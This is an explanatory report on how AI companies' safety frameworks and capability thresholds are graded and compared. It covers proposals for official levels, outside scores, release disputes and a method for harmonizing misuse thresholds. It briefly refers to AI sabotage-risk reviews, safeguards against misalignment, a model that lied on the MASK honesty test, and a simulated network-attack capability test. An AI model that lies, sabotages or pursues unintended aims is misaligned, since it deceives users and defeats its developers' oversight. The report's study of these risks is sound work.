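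The closest example of a dispute over a specific capability level involves OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The accusation doesn't establish a violation, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had named a level and written down the safeguards required at that level.

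### Two plans for official levels

Much of this difficulty arises because each company defines its own levels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed a remedy in 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first policy. Its proposal reused the name ASL and the outline of Anthropic's first three levels, and attached government powers to them.

| Level | Computing trigger | Ability | Needed for training | Needed for deployment |
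|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | No meaningful catastrophic risk | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Early but unreliable signs of danger | Registration | Government safety audits |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ | Substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or some autonomy | National approval of a safety plan | An approved limit on the risk of major harm |
| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ | Could lead to human-level general AI | International approval of a safety plan | Proof that the model meets its safety specification |

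The scheme would have affected small developers far more than SB 53 does. ASL-2 has no compute threshold, so a modest model that gave unreliable instructions for a weapon would have needed safety audits by the authorities in every country where people could use it. A company with six employees might have had to sell in one country or not at all. At the top level, ASL-4, the scheme required formal proof that a model was aligned with human values. Nobody knew how to provide such proof, so the requirement would have effectively banned ASL-4 models.

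The plan also defined ASL as a class of model, a meaning Anthropic later abandoned. If governments had adopted the scheme, "ASL-3 model" would be a correct legal term even though it is incorrect under Anthropic's own policy.

The newer plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, dates from November 2026 and names no author. It summarises its idea as "the government defines the hazard". Within six months, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together publish hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models.

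The proposal is modeled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that Anthropic imitated in 2023. It would have a public body that sells no AI models define the levels, which Anthropic's version lacked. It is doubtful that officials could define them well in six months. Anthropic spent three years on its thresholds, with direct access to its own models, and still found some of them hard to apply.

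The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) has started work on the content of such a scale. It gathered experts to discuss a standard set of risk tiers, and concluded that the tiers should quantify the expected harm from a model's capabilities wherever possible, as nuclear safety and aviation do. For instance, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would add 20 expected deaths a year. Nobody has reliable figures for this calculation, and the initiative accepted that some risks would need structured judgement instead.

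Named supporters of the general idea include Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that published a blueprint in August for binding federal standards enforced by government examiners. In September, it joined the Future of Life Institute and other organisations in writing to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they ask that government, "not AI companies", set the safety standards for advanced AI.

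An official scale would give buyers and courts a fixed meaning for each level, but would not by itself stop vendors from misusing it. Car companies advertised "Level 2+" even though the engineers' standard had no such level. The November plan would expose defence contractors to penalties if they misrepresented the safety of their systems, but it has no equivalent rule for a company that sells phone agents to dentists.

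## What outside graders found

No public body defines safety levels yet, so the nearest substitute for an official assessment of companies' safety language is a small set of grades from researchers and non-profits. Most of the smaller developers with grades score well below the labs whose terms they borrowed. But the graders rely almost entirely on what companies publish, and very few small companies have been graded.

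### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. The paper comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that helped G42 write its framework.

The 65 criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two other researchers reviewed all 780 scores.

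One criterion measures how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scored 100% for setting both a time interval and an amount of extra computing between tests. Naver scored 90% for the quarterly schedule in its first framework. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
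| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

The other five companies (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA) scored between 16% and 21%. Magic, Naver and Cohere had the three lowest scores. They averaged just under 10%, about a third of the 29% average for the three labs that had frameworks before Seoul.

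G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, entirely because of its governance score. On the other three groups it averaged about 20%, compared with 23% for each of those two. It scored 90% on each of three governance measures: setting up a risk committee of named officials, promising annual outside audits, and letting staff report problems anonymously. A company can write all of this into a framework before it has tested any models. SaferAI's help probably mattered too, because people who know what a good framework should contain tend to include it.

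On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Naver fits the second explanation, since its 2024 framework scored 90% for testing frequency but the 2026 version has no fixed testing interval.

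These scores have serious limits. A company gets credit for having a commitment, so one that sets a threshold far too high can still score well. The scores also don't reflect whether companies keep their commitments. xAI's framework promised to share test results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, before version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

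A more basic problem is that a company can raise its score by copying other companies' language. A company with six employees that put its own name on Anthropic's old policy would also score 34%, and if it combined the best passages from all twelve frameworks, it would score 54%, more than any real company. So although a low score is good evidence that a framework promises little, a company with a high score may not have the staff to keep its promises.

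### Promises made to the White House

Companies should find it harder to score well with copied text when graders look at conduct. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done.

They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%) and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

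The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Cohere got 43%, and Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI each got 37%. The six large developers in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business already suited the commitments better.

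The smaller signatories had less of an excuse under the White House commitments than they did at Seoul. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. For the September announcement, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best, so a developer two years behind the leaders still had to test its next flagship.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have done the work without publishing evidence of it. This limitation matters most for the security of model weights, where five of the 16 companies published some evidence of protection and 11 scored zero. Secrecy about weight security may be sensible, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief.

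The abstract gives the average for weight security as 17%, and the results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible. Five of the 16 companies received any credit, and none of them scored above 67%, so the average for all 16 could not exceed 21%.

Companies did not always lose points for saying nothing. On watermarking, 14 companies got full marks, many of them because they make no audio or visual models. Cohere got all four watermarking points, presumably because its models produce text. Excluding watermarking, it scored 9 points out of 26, or 35%. But companies that largely don't develop models could still score zero for not describing how they protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for each layer of the supply chain, which would also make it possible to grade a vendor fairly.

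### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades a mix of documents and conduct. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

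The institute chooses companies mainly by the strength of their models, so it left out G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere. It did grade Mistral, which came last, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), two Seoul signatories that had published no framework by December 2025. Z.ai still had none when the institute graded it.

On safety frameworks alone, Z.ai, which has no framework, got a D-, and xAI got only one step higher, a D, despite having published one. The institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation. It describes xAI's thresholds as effectively non-binding, because no procedure connects a breach to the decision to release a model.

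The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It chose not to grade the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough, whereas Wang and colleagues graded it and recorded zeros. Neither choice is wrong, but readers who see only the final numbers could easily miss the difference. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed on a D or some gave a C and others an F.

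### If the originals are weak, does copying lose anything?

Outside graders gave the top framework 34% and the top company a C+. Given such low scores, a small developer might reasonably doubt that it loses much by adopting only the vocabulary.

A vendor that copies a framework loses little by leaving out some parts of a threshold, such as the promise to stop, because the originals barely contain them. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and Anthropic has since weakened its policy. The AI Safety Index's experts concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. None of the twelve frameworks sets a firm numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

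Outsiders can check the labs' published evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match.

METR promised to publish an updated review if changes in the new public version materially affected its opinions. METR could check the report this way only because Anthropic had written down its assessment of a particular model and shared nonpublic material.

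The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on published evidence. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the argument of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the accusation. The group reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

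OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards to apply only to models that can also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. But a company that cannot measure this ability cannot show that a model lacks it. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body was responsible for settling the question before release.

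Gallagher describes two similar disputes. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 Google upgraded its Deep Think mode and more than doubled its score on a reasoning test, but did not publish new risk tests. Google first said the tests of the earlier model still applied, then said it had also run additional ones.

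Gallagher writes as a critic, and the companies might state their replies more strongly, but readers can compare each reply with a published rule and a published score. CallSphere claims "ASL-3 inheritance" but names no model and reports no test, so METR would have nothing to review. Metanthropic's model card did include results, so a comparison with OpenAI's card could show that they were copied.

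The objection therefore applies to the labs' promises but not to their evidence. If a company with a weak policy publishes its tests, outsiders can find the policy's faults and the company may then fix them. Outsiders can do very little with a borrowed label. However, the companies that publish the most attract most of the criticism, which gives companies a reason to stay quiet. Scoring silence as zero weakens that incentive, but only for companies that graders assess.

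### Putting different thresholds on one scale

A small developer that wants to borrow a real threshold has to choose between labs that define theirs differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a way to compare them. For misuse, they convert each threshold into expected harm:

harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

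They calculate this for each type of attack with and without AI, and add up the differences. Then they multiply the total by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, less than 1 for access by vetted customers, and potentially more than 1 for downloadable weights.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some attack, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The harm is $100 million. If a model raises attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the harm becomes $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. If the company admits only vetted customers and this cuts exposure to 5%, the model adds $4 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

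Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year if the public had access to it. A company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to bring the harm below $1 billion. They present these numbers as illustrations. Their starting point, the annual cost of cybercrime worldwide, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they supplied the release factors themselves. They also left out the ways AI helps defenders.

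Their proposed minimum standard for cyberattacks does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Under the common standard, two models from April 2026 would both have required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed it as High and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the model's ability triggered no requirements under that policy. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway.

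One lucky run would trigger the rule, although Anterola and colleagues designed it to prevent this. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement. A stricter version would need to require at least two or three successes.

Anterola and colleagues compare the thresholds for automated AI research by converting each rate of progress into months of extra progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate, which gives 12 extra months over a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold rate for "several months". If that means three months, the company makes 15 months of progress in 3, which is also 12 extra months. Anterola and colleagues adopt the fivefold rate as the common minimum. By their calculation, Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier trend, well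 short of that minimum.

### Could a small developer use this method?

The paper covers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a smaller company could probably use the cyber test. Ten attempts would take up to a billion tokens, which would cost about $2,000 at an assumed $2 per million. The company would also need the same simulated network and test software, which may be harder to get than the money.

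A model with zero successes may still be unsafe. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, it has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. Running 30 attempts lowers that chance to about 4% and would cost roughly $6,000 at the same price per attempt. A developer that plans to release its weights should want the larger test, because it cannot restrict access afterwards.

The standard for automated research is a poor fit for small developers. It compares a company's newest model with the company's own earlier trend, which a start-up may not have. A start-up that catches up quickly with well-known methods could also exceed the fivefold rate without automating any research.

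Anterola and colleagues could not set a working standard for biological weapons. They found no test that covers every stage from idea to attack, still separates strong models from weaker ones, and has been checked by several groups. This leaves a small developer with one usable test out of three. Still, a buyer would learn far more from a statement that a model failed all 30 attempts at a named attack than from the words "aligned with leading frameworks".

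### Where the grades agree, and who has none

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not graded | F |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
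| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |
| Mistral | No framework to grade | Not graded | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three gradings. Eight companies, including Amazon and NVIDIA, appear in both percentage studies, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. This agreement is limited evidence that the grades are accurate, because all three gradings reward companies for publishing a lot, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI.

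The graders disagree most clearly about Meta and Google. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework contains more explicit commitments, while the AI Safety Index, which uses a broader range of evidence, puts Google well ahead. Cohere's results also differ between assessments. It came last of twelve for its framework but beat at least five companies on the White House commitments, which makes sense for a company that rejected catastrophic thresholds and concentrated on everyday risks.

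The three gradings cover 24 companies. G42, Magic and Naver have one grade each, and Naver has since replaced the document that was graded. METR's comparison of what each framework contains adds no companies. The White House study includes some large software vendors, such as Salesforce, but no grading includes a small fine-tuner or a company like CallSphere. The studies of Hugging Face cards cover many more developers but measure only basic documentation. Auditors' certificates don't cover capability thresholds.

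Filling this gap would take a fairly large study. Suppose researchers picked 200 vendors at random, 20 of them used the labs' terms, and 5 of those 20 reported a test of their own product. The 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 9% to 49%, which is too wide to be much use. The researchers would do better to search a few thousand websites, grade only the vendors that use the terms, and ask each one for its evidence before recording a zero.
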